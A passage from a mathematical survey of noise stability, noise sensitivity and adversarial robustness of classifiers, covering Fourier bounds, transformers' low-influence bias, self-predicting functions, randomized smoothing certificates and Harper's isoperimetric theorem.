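Both logarithms are negative, so the right-hand side is positive. The appendix of Haris and colleagues has this formula, but Lemma 1 in the main text takes the logarithm of 1 − δ/τ to base 1/ρ, which reverses the sign. The printed threshold is therefore always negative, and the lemma would hold at every degree. The function f(x) = x₁ is a counterexample. At ρ = 0.98 it has δ = 0.02, so for τ = 0.05 the printed lemma would allow T = 1 and leave at most 5% of the weight at degree 1 or above, but all of the function's weight is at degree 1. The corrected formula gives T = 26.

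Haris and colleagues then bound the weight at degree 15 and above in four models, using average sensitivity and noise stability separately. The values are given as printed, and their caption describes them as percentages of weight.

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

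Noise stability gives the smaller bound for every model, which Haris and colleagues take as evidence that it estimates the spectrum better, but the result is puzzling. A unit of weight at degree k adds k/15 to the bound from average sensitivity and (1 − ρ^k)/(1 − ρ^15) to the bound from noise stability. Below degree 15, the second contribution is larger, so noise stability can give the smaller bound only if some weight lies well above degree 15. For RoBERTa, the gap between 0.19 and 0.02 would require the weight above the cut-off to have an average degree of at least 142. Either these models have a thin tail at extremely high degrees, or the two columns do not describe the same spectrum, which could happen if the influences were computed from gradients and the stability from noise on whole inputs.

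In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average over all tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Noise can therefore change the weights as well as the values being averaged, which does not happen in the networks of the previous section. Haris and colleagues analyse a single layer with Gaussian inputs and very long representations. If the matrices that set the weights multiply to the identity, each token attends only to itself, and the output's stability is proportional to ρ. If their product is random, each token attends to a single other token, chosen roughly at random, and noise can change which one. The stability is then proportional to ρ times the probability that the choice stays the same.

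### Training for stability

Haris and colleagues also added noise stability to the training objective. At each step they run the model on the input and on a noisy copy, and reward it when the two lists of output probabilities agree. This takes one extra pass through the model. The noisy copy keeps each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise replaces it with a random one. A random bit matches the original half the time, so the noise rate is about 24% at ρ = 0.05, the setting they used for parity.

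They tried this on tasks that show grokking, where a model's performance on new examples jumps suddenly after a long plateau. In addition modulo 113, the jump came after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500. They call this a 36% acceleration, which means 27% fewer iterations. They also report a speed-up of about 35% for the parity of two or three bits hidden among 10 to 100, with some labels wrong.

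On Wikipedia text, the model with the added term took 1,000 iterations to reach 70% accuracy at predicting the next token, and the model without it took 4,000. The model was tiny, with four layers, 30 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training sequences. Haris and colleagues used the same random seed with and without the extra term, so these comparisons do not show how much the timing varies between seeds. They call the effect on grokking unexpected. The speedup on modular addition is odd because the added term rewards stability, yet changing either number always changes the answer.

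In the parity runs without the extra term, the transformer was highly stable when its weights were random. During training, its stability fell towards that of the target, which for the parity of k bits is ρ^k, or 0.125 for three bits at ρ = 1/2. The fall began well before performance on new examples improved. So the initial bias towards stable functions does not prevent a transformer from learning a less stable one, at least when the target involves only two or three bits. Parities of so few bits are still noise stable in the formal sense, however long the input is.

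### Accuracy under random noise

People who test classifiers usually report accuracy with and without noise rather than the flip probability, and these accuracies don't determine it. With two classes, suppose noise makes right answers wrong for a share a of inputs and wrong answers right for a share b. The flip probability is a + b, while the accuracy lost is a − b. If a spam filter's accuracy drops from 95% to 90%, its answer changes for at least 5% and at most 15% of messages. A classifier with 50% accuracy may lose no accuracy even if noise changes its answers constantly.

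Conversely, Peters and colleagues note that the error rate under noise is at most the clean error rate plus ε times the total influence. A filter with 2% error on clean messages and a total influence of 3 therefore has at most 5% error at 1% noise. They use this bound to explain why transformers trained on clean strings stay accurate on noisy ones, since such networks tend to learn functions with low influence. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which noisy text made language models worse at mathematics. This fits the bound, because a single wrong digit can change the answer to a sum.

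The bound assumes uniform inputs and independent flips. Araya and colleagues' tests of spiking networks on images had independent flips but not uniform inputs, and tests on real data often have neither. Random pixel noise in a photograph is closer to the Gaussian definition, because every pixel changes a little and none flips. Neighbouring pixels also tend to agree, so a classifier can average much of the noise away, which it cannot do when the input bits are independent coin tosses. Blur, fog and image compression, which are common in tests of image classifiers, change neighbouring pixels together, so a noise rate per pixel describes them poorly.

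Typing errors fit the Boolean model even less well. If 5% of letters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and a misspelt word often splits into several unusual ones, so one wrong letter can alter a whole stretch of the input. But the surrounding words often make clear what the writer meant, whereas uniform bits carry no information about one another.

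## Can a classifier be both accurate and robust to random noise?

It depends mostly on the task. An accurate classifier agrees with the correct answers almost everywhere, so noise changes its output about as often as it changes the correct answer. A short inequality makes this precise for uniform random bits, but the inequality can fail for photographs and text.

### Accurate classifiers inherit the task's flip probability

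Let f be the target function, which gives the correct answer for every input, and let g be a classifier that gets a share δ of inputs wrong. Then

|flip probability of g − flip probability of f| ≤ 2δ.

To prove this, draw a uniformly random input x and its noisy copy x'. If g is correct on both, its output changes from x to x' exactly when the correct answer does. So one can change without the other only if g is wrong on x or x'. Both strings are uniformly distributed, so g is wrong on each with probability δ, and the chance of at least one error is at most 2δ.

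Suppose the correct rule for spam is the majority of the 101 features. Noise at 1% changes the majority 5.4% of the time, so a filter with 2% error changes its answer between 1.4% and 9.4% of the time. If the correct rule is parity, which changes 43.5% of the time, a filter with 2% error changes its answer between 39.5% and 47.5% of the time. These ranges hold for any architecture or training method.

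The bound is close to the best possible. If no message is spam and the filter wrongly flags a random 2% of strings, the correct answer never changes, but the filter's flip probability approaches 3.9% as the number of bits grows.

We can compare the filter's answer to a garbled message with f(x'), the correct answer for the string that arrived, or with f(x), the correct answer for the original message. The error rate against f(x') stays at 2%, because x' is as typical an input as x, but the parity filter is wrong at least 41.5% of the time against f(x). The first standard suits a calculator, which should answer 12 if it receives 7 + 5 instead of 7 + 3, but most people want the second for a message with typing errors.

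The inequality also shows that a stable classifier must make errors on a sensitive task. No threshold function changes its output more than 8.0% of the time at 1% noise, so every threshold function is wrong about parity on at least 17.7% of inputs. The real error is much larger. For a target f and a classifier g, the average of f(x)g(x) is the sum of the products f̂(S)ĝ(S) of their Fourier coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the terms up to any degree K add up to at most the square root of f's weight up to K, and the remaining terms add up to at most the square root of g's weight above K. If the targets are balanced and noise sensitive, the first bound vanishes as n grows, for any fixed K. If the classifiers are noise stable, a large enough K makes the second bound small for every n. The average of f(x)g(x) therefore tends to 0, and the error rate tends to 50%.

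### When noisy inputs no longer look like the data

The proof uses the uniform distribution only once, to show that g errs on noisy inputs as often as on clean ones. If the noise changes the distribution of the inputs, the bound becomes δ + δ', where δ' is the error rate on noisy inputs. A test on clean data does not measure δ'.

An artificial example shows that equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in their robustness to noise. Suppose that every real message has either all 101 features or none of them, and is spam if it has them all. A filter could look at the first feature, take the majority of all 101, or compute their parity. All three are always right on real messages; parity works because 101 is odd. If noise flips each feature independently with probability 1%, the first filter gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, the majority filter practically never does, and the parity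 filter does 43.5% of the time. The filters differ only on strings that real messages never produce, so no test on real messages can tell them apart. Which one a network learns depends on the biases of its training, such as a transformer's bias towards functions with low influence.

Majority does well here because the features repeat one another, and a classifier can use the repetition to undo the damage.

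Jonasson and colleagues point out that a typical input for a digit classifier is a handwritten digit. A uniformly random black-and-white picture of 784 pixels looks like static. Flipping 1% of a handwritten digit's pixels adds about eight mostly isolated specks, which pens rarely leave.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treat clean and noisy photographs as two distributions and assume that noise doesn't change the correct label. The target's flip probability is then zero, and a classifier that was always right on both kinds of photograph would never change its prediction when noise was added. They cite evidence that image models of the time were accurate on clean photographs but distinctly worse than people on noisy ones.

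Random noise moves photographs far from anything in the training data. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves nearly every image by a distance of about 5.5. Natural photographs are smoother than these noisy copies, so a network trained only on clean images has seen almost nothing like them. When Ford and colleagues added noisy images to the training data, the networks tolerated stronger noise before reaching an error rate of 1%. But in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), accuracy dropped significantly under random noise of up to ±1 per pixel, on images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. The assumption that noise leaves the label unchanged is also doubtful at that level, because noise this strong can hide what the picture shows.

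The inequality does hold for real data under a different kind of noise, which replaces a randomly chosen feature with a fresh draw from its distribution given all the other features. The altered message then has the same distribution as the original, so the bound of 2δ applies. In text, this means replacing a word with another that people might have written in the same place. Sometimes the new word reverses the meaning of the sentence, and an accurate classifier should then change its answer.

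### The best guess from a noisy input

Suppose the filter receives only the garbled string x' and must give the answer for the original message x. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, study the best guess, which is whichever answer is more likely given x'. Since x and x' have symmetric roles, the average of f(x) given x' is Tf(x'), where T is the noise operator. The best guess is therefore the sign of Tf(x'), and it is right with probability (1 + |Tf(x')|)/2.

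For a random Boolean function, this is hardly better than a coin toss when the noise flips several bits. The average of |Tf| is at most the square root of the average of (Tf)², and the average of (Tf)² over random functions is ((1 − ε)² + ε²)^n. So, on average over f, the best guess beats chance by at most

½ ((1 − ε)² + ε²)^(n/2).

For n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the base is 0.905 and its 50th power is 0.0068, so the average accuracy is at most 50.34%. This limit applies to any classifier, even one that stores the whole table of f. Applying f to the noisy string gives the correct label 50.30% of the time.

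Weinberger and Shayevitz prove that, for any function f, the best guess of f's original value from a noisy string is wrong at least half as often as f applied to that string. To see why, let x and z be two independent noisy copies of the same string y, and let p be the probability that f(x) = 1 given y. Then f(x) and f(z) differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, the error of the best guess of f(x) from y. The strings x and z differ in each bit with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is at least ε, so f(x) and f(z) differ at least as often as noise at rate ε changes f. Noise at rate ε therefore changes f with probability at most twice the best guess's error.

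The best guess can also be useless. For the random filter that flags 10% of all strings, a flagged string is still flagged after 1% noise only 43% of the time, so the best guess is always "not spam". That guess is wrong for 10% of messages, while the filter itself is wrong for 11.5%.

Weinberger and Shayevitz call a function self-predicting at a given noise rate if it is its own best guess there. They show that two familiar kinds of function are self-predicting at every noise rate:

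- Parities of any set of bits, including the dictator, because noise multiplies the parity by a positive number and leaves its sign alone.
- Majority of an odd number of bits.

The result for majority is less obvious, because most of the nearest strings can have the other answer. If a string of 101 bits has 51 ones, flipping a single bit changes the majority in 51 cases and preserves it in 50. The proof uses symmetry. Flipping every bit of this string gives one with 50 ones, which can be reordered so that it has ones only where the original does. Noise preserves the monotonicity and symmetry of majority, so T of majority is at least as large at the original string as at the flipped one. Flipping every bit also changes the sign of T of majority, so its value at the original string cannot be negative.

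Products of self-predicting functions on separate bits are also self-predicting, such as the majority of one block times the parity of another. Some weighted majorities are too, such as the one with weights 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, but many are not. One that is not returns x₁ unless all the other bits differ from it. On 101 bits with 1% noise, if the noisy string has x₁ = −1 and every other bit equal to 1, the function returns 1. But it returned 1 on the original string with probability only 37%, because the other bits were probably not unanimous before the noise. One weighted majority on 11 bits is self-predicting at noise rates below 22.8% and above 34.4%, but not in between.

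Every function is self-predicting if the noise leaves the whole string unchanged at least half the time, which happens at noise rates up to 1 − 2^(−1/n). For 101 bits, that limit is 0.68%, or about 0.69 flipped bits on average. Weinberger and Shayevitz show that the share of self-predicting functions shrinks doubly exponentially in n if the average number of flipped bits is fixed at a value above 1, or if the noise rate is fixed at a value below about 9.7%. But a function fails to be self-predicting if the best guess differs from it on even one string, so the best guess for a random function can still agree with it almost everywhere.

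Being self-predicting says little about robustness, since even parity has this property.

A guess is also only one way to use the noisy string. Information theory measures, in bits, how much x' reveals about f(x) altogether. For a dictator, the answer is 1 − H(ε), where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

At 1% noise, the noisy input gives 0.919 bits of information about the output of a dictator (a function that returns one of its input bits), compared with 0.012 for parity on 101 bits. Courtade and Kumar conjectured in 2013 that no Boolean function retains more than a dictator. Chen, Gohari and colleagues proved this in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) and verified the whole proof in Lean, a proof checker. They track how the uncertainty about f(x) grows with the noise. Its growth rate is a sum over the edges of the hypercube, and repeatedly halving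 the cube reduces the problem to one inequality about two random variables. *Dictators are most informative* (2026) gives an independent proof.

Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, give a third proof and also consider functions with k output bits, which can sort inputs into 2^k classes. The natural benchmark is copying k input bits. They found functions that retain more information than copying does for every k of 8 or more, and conjecture that copying is best for k from 2 to 7.

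### Smoothing a classifier

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses noise to make an existing classifier more robust. The method runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to images. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) covers discrete noise, including independent bit flips. For a classifier g on bits, the smoothed classifier returns the sign of Tg, or an estimate of it. Here the user chooses the noise rate ε.

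Smoothing comes with a certificate, a guarantee that no change of up to r bits alters the smoothed answer. For r = 1, let y differ from x in one bit. Any string is at most (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to be a noisy copy of y as of x. If g gives the less common answer on a share q of the copies of x, it does so on at most q(1 − ε)/ε of the copies of y. The majority is therefore the same at y whenever

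q < ε/(2(1 − ε)).

At ε = 20% the right-hand side is 12.5%, so no single flip can change the smoothed answer if more than 87.5% of the copies agree. With r flips the ratio becomes ((1 − ε)/ε)^r, which gives the following minimum shares of agreeing copies.

| Noise used for smoothing | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.995% | 99.99995% |
| 5% | 97.4% | 99.86% | 99.993% |
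| 20% | 87.5% | 96.9% | 99.2% |

For more flips this calculation is too strict, because few strings reach the largest ratio. Lee and colleagues rank the strings by their ratios and assume the worst case, where g gives the less common answer on the strings with the highest ratios first. At 20% noise and four flips, this lowers the required agreement from 99.8% to 99.3%. They prove that no method can guarantee more if it knows only how many copies agree. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this use of agreement counts alone the black-box property of smoothing, which lets smoothing work with any classifier without modification.

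In practice, the user must estimate the agreement from a sample. Lee and colleagues draw 100,000 noisy copies and use a 99.9% lower confidence limit. Even if all the copies agree, that limit is 99.993%, too low to certify two flips at 1% noise. Certifying more flips therefore requires heavier noise, which makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers correctly labeled 67% of clean images at noise level 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

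The certificate can also greatly understate the classifier's robustness. Lee and colleagues smoothed a network for black-and-white handwritten digits and certified correct answers for 92.1% of the test images against one flipped pixel and 77.4% against two. By trying every possible change, they found the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%.

Flipping 0s and 1s at the same rate suits some data badly. If a message has only 5 of the 101 features, 5% noise adds almost five false features on average. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) covers noise with separate flip rates for 0s and 1s, including noise that only deletes features. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends certificates to inputs that mix discrete and continuous features.

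Whether smoothing helps depends on the task's Fourier spectrum, because noise acts as what Zhao calls a "low-pass filter". Suppose the correct rule is the majority of 101 bits, and the classifier follows it except on a random 5% of strings. If noise flips each bit with probability 5%, only 0.6% of the noisy copies equal the original string, so an isolated error has little effect on the majority vote over copies. The hardest strings have 51 bits on one side and 50 on the other, and the classifier is still right on about 57% of their copies. With enough copies, smoothing corrects practically every error.

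Suppose the correct rule is parity and the classifier computes it perfectly. At 5% noise, the classifier is right on only 50.0012% of noisy copies. The exact sign of Tg is still correct, since parity is self-predicting, but a vote among 100,000 copies finds it just 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The vote would need almost two billion copies per message to be right 84% of the time.

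Certified robustness also conflicts with accuracy on parity. If the smoothed classifier is correct at x and certified against one flip, it gives the same answer at all 101 neighbours of x. Flipping one bit changes the parity, so that answer is wrong at every neighbour. Each wrong string has only 101 neighbours, so counting the edges between the correct, certified inputs and the wrong ones shows that the share of inputs with a correct, certified answer is at most the error rate.

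### Training on noisy inputs

Cohen et al. and Lee et al. train their classifiers on noisy copies of the inputs with the original labels. This is sensible if the classifier will receive noisy inputs. Peters et al. ask whether a network trained this way can learn the rule for clean inputs. They draw a uniform string, compute its label, and then flip each bit with a fixed probability, leaving the label unchanged. They train the network on the noisy strings and use clean strings for the final test.

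Transformers did well on some standard functions. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise rate to compute the majority of 5 bits hidden among 20 or 40, and of 3 bits hidden among 50, with 2,000 examples per run. At modest noise, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM and close to the theoretical optimum. In some runs, transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits among 20 from noisy examples, which the LSTMs practically never did.

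Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are unusual, however, because they are self-predicting, meaning that the function that best predicts the labels from noisy strings is also the correct rule for clean strings. For most functions the two differ, so a network that learns the best predictor from noisy strings learns the wrong rule for clean ones.

Peters and colleagues tested this on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, with 10-bit inputs, 5,000 training examples per function and noise rates of up to 30%. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but generally failed to recover the original function. They were worse at recovering it when the best guess had a much lower total influence than the original. That alone doesn't show that the transformers' preference for low influence was responsible, because in those cases the best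 guess also tended to be more accurate on the noisy data, so any good learner would have chosen it.

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues built a function that reads 8 of 14 bits and returns 1 when exactly three or four of the 8 are ones. At 20% noise, a noisy string with two ones came from a string with three or four ones 51.8% of the time, so the best predictor from noisy strings also returns 1 for two ones. This predictor is wrong on 10.9% of clean strings. Its total influence is 2.6, against 3.5 for the true function, and it is right on 62.4% of noisy strings, against 62.0%. In a sample of 10,000, its expected lead is 39 examples, with a random variation of about 33, so the data barely distinguish the two functions.

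The transformers moved towards the low-influence guess. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising their training examples. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' training objective that rewards high total influence, and most of the transformers came much closer to the true function. The abstract describes this term as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, but the experiment penalises low sensitivity. The term helped only within a narrow range of strengths. It also failed at 32% noise when the true function was the majority of 4 of 30 bits, with ties counted as 1. In that case, the best guess is much more accurate than the true function.

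Total influence usually falls in this way, but not always. Peters and colleagues found no exception among all functions of up to four bits, or among several million random functions of five to eight bits, but they found a six-bit threshold function whose best guess has a higher total influence than the function itself.

Peters and colleagues suggest that language models might have similar trouble learning exact rules, such as arithmetic, from text with many errors, though they tested only strings of bits. The effects they found appeared only under fairly heavy noise. At noise rates below about 10%, the best guess was usually the true function. This fits Weinberger and Shayevitz's guarantee that every function of five bits is self-predicting up to a noise rate of 12.9%, and every function of seven bits up to 9.4%. For a rule that depends on 101 bits, the guarantee holds only up to 0.68%.

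## Does stability under random noise protect against chosen changes?

Stability under random noise gives very little protection against chosen changes. The flip probability measures how often random flips change the output. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone who knows the function and the input picks in order to change the output. Protection against it depends on the input's distance to the other class, which is the smallest number of flips that changes the output. Accounts of fragile neural networks often confuse the two kinds of robustness, although *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) already defined them separately.

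Two functions can be equally stable under random noise but differ greatly in how many chosen flips it takes to change their answers. A tribes filter with 710 lists of ten features flags half of all messages. At 1% noise its answer changes 6.4% of the time, the same rate as majority on 7,101 bits. But 99.9% of unflagged messages have a list with only one feature missing, so a single flip gets them flagged. Unflagging a message takes 1.4 chosen flips on average, one for each complete list. Changing the majority's answer takes 34 on average.

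| Function on about 7,100 bits | Flip probability at 1% noise | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| One bit copied to the output | 1% | 1 |
| Tribes | 6.4% | 1.2 |
| Majority | 6.4% | 34 |
| Random function | 50% | 1 |
| Parity | 50% | 1 |

The copied bit is the most stable balanced function of all, yet one chosen flip always changes it.

### The greatest possible distance

Even majority gives only modest protection, and no balanced function does better, because of a theorem that Harper proved in 1966. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a given number of flips of one central string. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (Räty, 2018) gives the theorem's general form, which is that among all sets of a given size, a Hamming ball, with some of the strings one flip farther out added if necessary, has the fewest strings within t flips of it, for every t.

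For 10,000 bits, the extreme set that holds exactly half of all strings is one class of the majority function on 9,999 of the bits, namely the strings with at most 4,999 ones among those bits. Strings more than r flips away from this set have at least 5,000 + r ones among the same bits. The number of ones has mean 4,999.5 and standard deviation 50, so at r = 98 these strings make up 2.499% of the hypercube. They all lie in the other class, which is half of the hypercube, so they make up 4.998% of that class. At r = 97 they make up 5.2% of it.

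By Harper's theorem, no balanced function has more inputs beyond a given number of flips from the other class than majority does. So for every balanced function on 10,000 bits, at least 95% of the inputs in each class are within 98 flips of the other class. For large n, the distance is about 0.98√n flips, and for our spam filter with 101 features it is 10.

Random flips have much less effect than chosen ones. At 1% noise, which flips 100 of 10,000 bits on average, majority's answer on a random input changes about 6.4% of the time. If 5,040 of the 9,999 bits that majority reads are ones, flipping 41 of those ones changes the answer. Noise that flips 100 random bits on average changes it less than once in 10,000 tries, and noise that flips 1,000 changes it only 14% of the time, because most of the random flips cancel out.

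Few other functions protect against chosen changes nearly as well as majority does. Räty notes that when a set has exactly the size of a Hamming ball, only a ball has the fewest neighbours. Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, prove that sets with nearly the smallest possible boundary are close to Hamming balls or to a generalised form of them.

If one class is smaller than the other, the protection is lopsided. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, derive from Harper's theorem that if a set holds a share μ of all strings, then for large n at least a share μ' of all strings lies within

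r ≈ √n (Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

flips of it, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian falls below with probability μ. Suppose a filter on 10,000 features flags 10% of all strings. Then at least 95% of the flagged strings are within 65 flips of losing the flag, while the guarantee for 95% of the unflagged strings is 149 flips. Spammers have the easier task, since they want to escape the smaller class.

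An attacker may have to choose which bits to control before seeing the message. For majority on 9,999 bits, an attacker who controls any 195 positions can produce either answer on 95% of inputs. That is twice the earlier number because about half of the controlled bits already have the value the attacker wants. Garban and Steif report a theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial that covers other functions. If neither class's share of inputs approaches zero as n grows, controlling some set of slightly more than n/ln n positions lets the attacker determine the output on nearly all inputs.

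### Flips that lead to a wrong answer

A classifier can change its output and still be correct. If the correct rule is majority and the classifier computes it perfectly, 98 flips can change its answer on 95% of inputs, but the correct answer changes too. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of a successful attack, which compare the new output with the old output, with the correct answer for the original input, or with the correct answer for the altered input. They recommend the last, because only that one guarantees that the classifier is wrong on the altered input. The three definitions agree when the classifier was right on the original input and the alteration doesn't change the correct answer, as with a photograph that looks unchanged to people.

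Under the recommended definition, Harper's theorem applies to the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so it limits the robustness of every classifier that makes any errors. Suppose a classifier for any task on 10,000 uniform bits has an error rate of 1%. By the formula above, 117 flips are enough to turn half of all inputs into errors, and 234 are enough for 99% of them. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only doubles the number of flips that are enough for half of all inputs, to about 238.

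Harper's theorem guarantees that these flips exist but gives no method for finding them. Any attacker can see which bits to flip for majority, but finding them may be much harder for a classifier with rare, scattered errors.

### Noise sensitivity implies short distances

Every balanced function has an average distance of order √n at most. If a balanced sequence is noise sensitive, its average distance must be small even compared with √n. The proof uses the Fourier expansion.

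Let f be balanced, let d(x) be the distance from x to the other class, and let h(x) = f(x)(d(x) − 1/2). A single flip changes h by at most 1. If the flip leaves the output alone, the distance changes by at most 1. If it changes the output, both distances are 1, and h moves between 1/2 and −1/2. Half the change in h when bit i flips therefore has a mean square of at most 1/4. This mean square is also the sum of the squared coefficients of h over the sets that contain i. Adding up the n bits gives

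Σ |S| ĥ(S)² ≤ n/4.

The squared coefficients of h on nonempty sets therefore total at most n/4, and those above degree K total at most n/(4K). Since f(x)² = 1, the average of f(x)h(x) is the average of d(x) − 1/2. It also equals the sum of f̂(S)ĥ(S), in which the empty set adds nothing because f is balanced. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for every K,

average distance ≤ 1/2 + (√n/2) × (√(W₁ + … + W_K) + 1/√K).

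In a noise-sensitive sequence, the weights W₁ to W_K tend to 0 for every fixed K, however large, so the average distance divided by √n tends to 0. For a random function on 10,000 bits, with K = 4,700, the bound is 1.2 flips and the true value is almost exactly 1.

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to all degrees at once gives an upper bound of 1/2 + √n/2 flips for any balanced function. At 10,000 bits, the bound is 50.5 flips, not far above the exact maximum of 40.4 that follows from Harper's theorem.

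An attacker also needs no skill against a noise-sensitive classifier. At any fixed noise rate, about half of the noisy copies of most inputs are in the other class, so an attacker could draw copies at random until one works. That copy may have far more flipped bits than a well-chosen change would need.

The implication does not run the other way, since the copied bit has distance 1 everywhere and is noise stable.

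### Images and the factor √d

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the counterpart of Harper's theorem for inputs made of d real numbers, and *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) describes the parallel. Among sets of equal probability, those on one side of a flat boundary have the smallest neighborhoods. If the d numbers are independent standard Gaussians, any classifier that splits the inputs in half has at least 95% of them within distance 1.96 of the other class, however large d is. A typical input has length about √d, which is about 55 when d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

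A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the shortest step across it is perpendicular to it. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step's length is in that direction, so a random step must be about √d times as long as the shortest one to cross.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same relation holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also considered an attacker who can choose any combination of m random directions, and found that the factor falls to √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the attacker's change needs to be only about ten times as long as the shortest possible one. They tested this case on four image networks, with 1,000 images for each, and the average changes were 4% to 10% longer than predicted. For ImageNet photographs, √d is about 400, and the random noise needed to change a network's answer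 was clearly visible, while the smallest adversarial change was not.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the relation to other kinds of noise. They measured how strong the noise had to be before 1.5% of the noisy copies of an image received a different label. For VGG-19, a network from 2014, this strength was roughly proportional to √d times the smallest adversarial change on 200 ImageNet photographs. They also rounded the pixel values of 8,000 photographs, and most kept their label even with 3 bits per pixel. For noise concentrated on a few pixels, a typical linear classifier has a slightly larger factor, about √(2d ln d). The factor grows at the same rate for De Palma and colleagues' random ReLU networks, where changing the label takes about n/3 random flips but only about √(n/ln n) chosen ones.

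If the decision boundary is flat, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes an input across a boundary at distance r with probability Φ(−r/σ), so the distance can be calculated from the measured error rate. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 changes the label of 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph. That error rate may look harmless, but it means the boundary is only 0.23 away, while the noise moves the image by about 5.5, which is 24 times as far.

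### Data that leave more room

The isoperimetric bounds assume that inputs are spread over the whole space. Diochnos and colleagues point out that their results do not cover distributions that produce images, voices or other practical data. If real inputs occupy only a small part of the hypercube, the classes can be much further apart than √n.

A counting argument shows that a very large number of strings can all be far apart. Choose strings of 10,000 bits one at a time, and after each choice discard every string within 1,000 flips of it. Each choice discards at most 2^(10,000 × H(0.1)), or about 2^4,690 strings, where H is the entropy function from the discussion of dictators. At least 2^5,310 strings can therefore be chosen, and any two of them differ in more than 1,000 bits. If these strings are the only real inputs, they can have any labels, even ones assigned by coin tosses. A classifier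 that returns the label of the nearest of these strings is still correct after any 500 flips, five times the number that Harper's theorem allows for uniform inputs.

Such a classifier may not be quick to compute, and training may not find it. In the earlier example of messages with all 101 features or none, majority and parity both classify every real message correctly, but majority withstands any 50 flips while a single flip changes parity's output. Isoperimetric arguments can also concern the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses such inequalities on a group of rotations. Its result concerns networks before training, so it leaves open how much of the possible robustness a trained network can achieve.

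### Accuracy under attack in 2026

Researchers usually measure adversarial robustness on photographs. The attacker may change every pixel value by at most a small amount, such as 8/255 of the full range. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, searches for a change that causes an error. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. For each test, the table gives the most robust network and the best accuracy of any ordinary network on unaltered images.

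| Test and allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the difference from the last column comes from network design. The robust networks score 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the list may lag behind current methods.

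The experiments in *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) allow a direct comparison of random and chosen changes. Ye and colleagues started from CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples, which classified 82.2% of unaltered images correctly and 47.0% under AutoAttack. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every input, with no further training, lowered the accuracy under attack to 39.0%. They then froze the networks, inserted small trainable functions before the activations, and trained only these functions on noisy images under attack.

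The adapted network classified 83.0% of images correctly despite the noise, which moves each image by about 5.5. The attacker can move an image by at most 1.74, less than a third as far, but AutoAttack still reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Smoothing the noisy image with an edge-preserving filter raised accuracy under attack to 76.1%.

The attacker in these tests knows everything about the system except the noise the system will draw next. The attacker's best response is to average the attack direction over many draws, and the mean squared error of that average is inversely proportional to the number of draws. The network's accuracy fell as the attacker averaged over more draws, but it held up better with the filter over the range that Ye and colleagues tried. When they removed the noise from the adapted network, its accuracy under attack was 37.4%, lower than before the adaptation, so the gain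 depends on noise that the attacker cannot predict.

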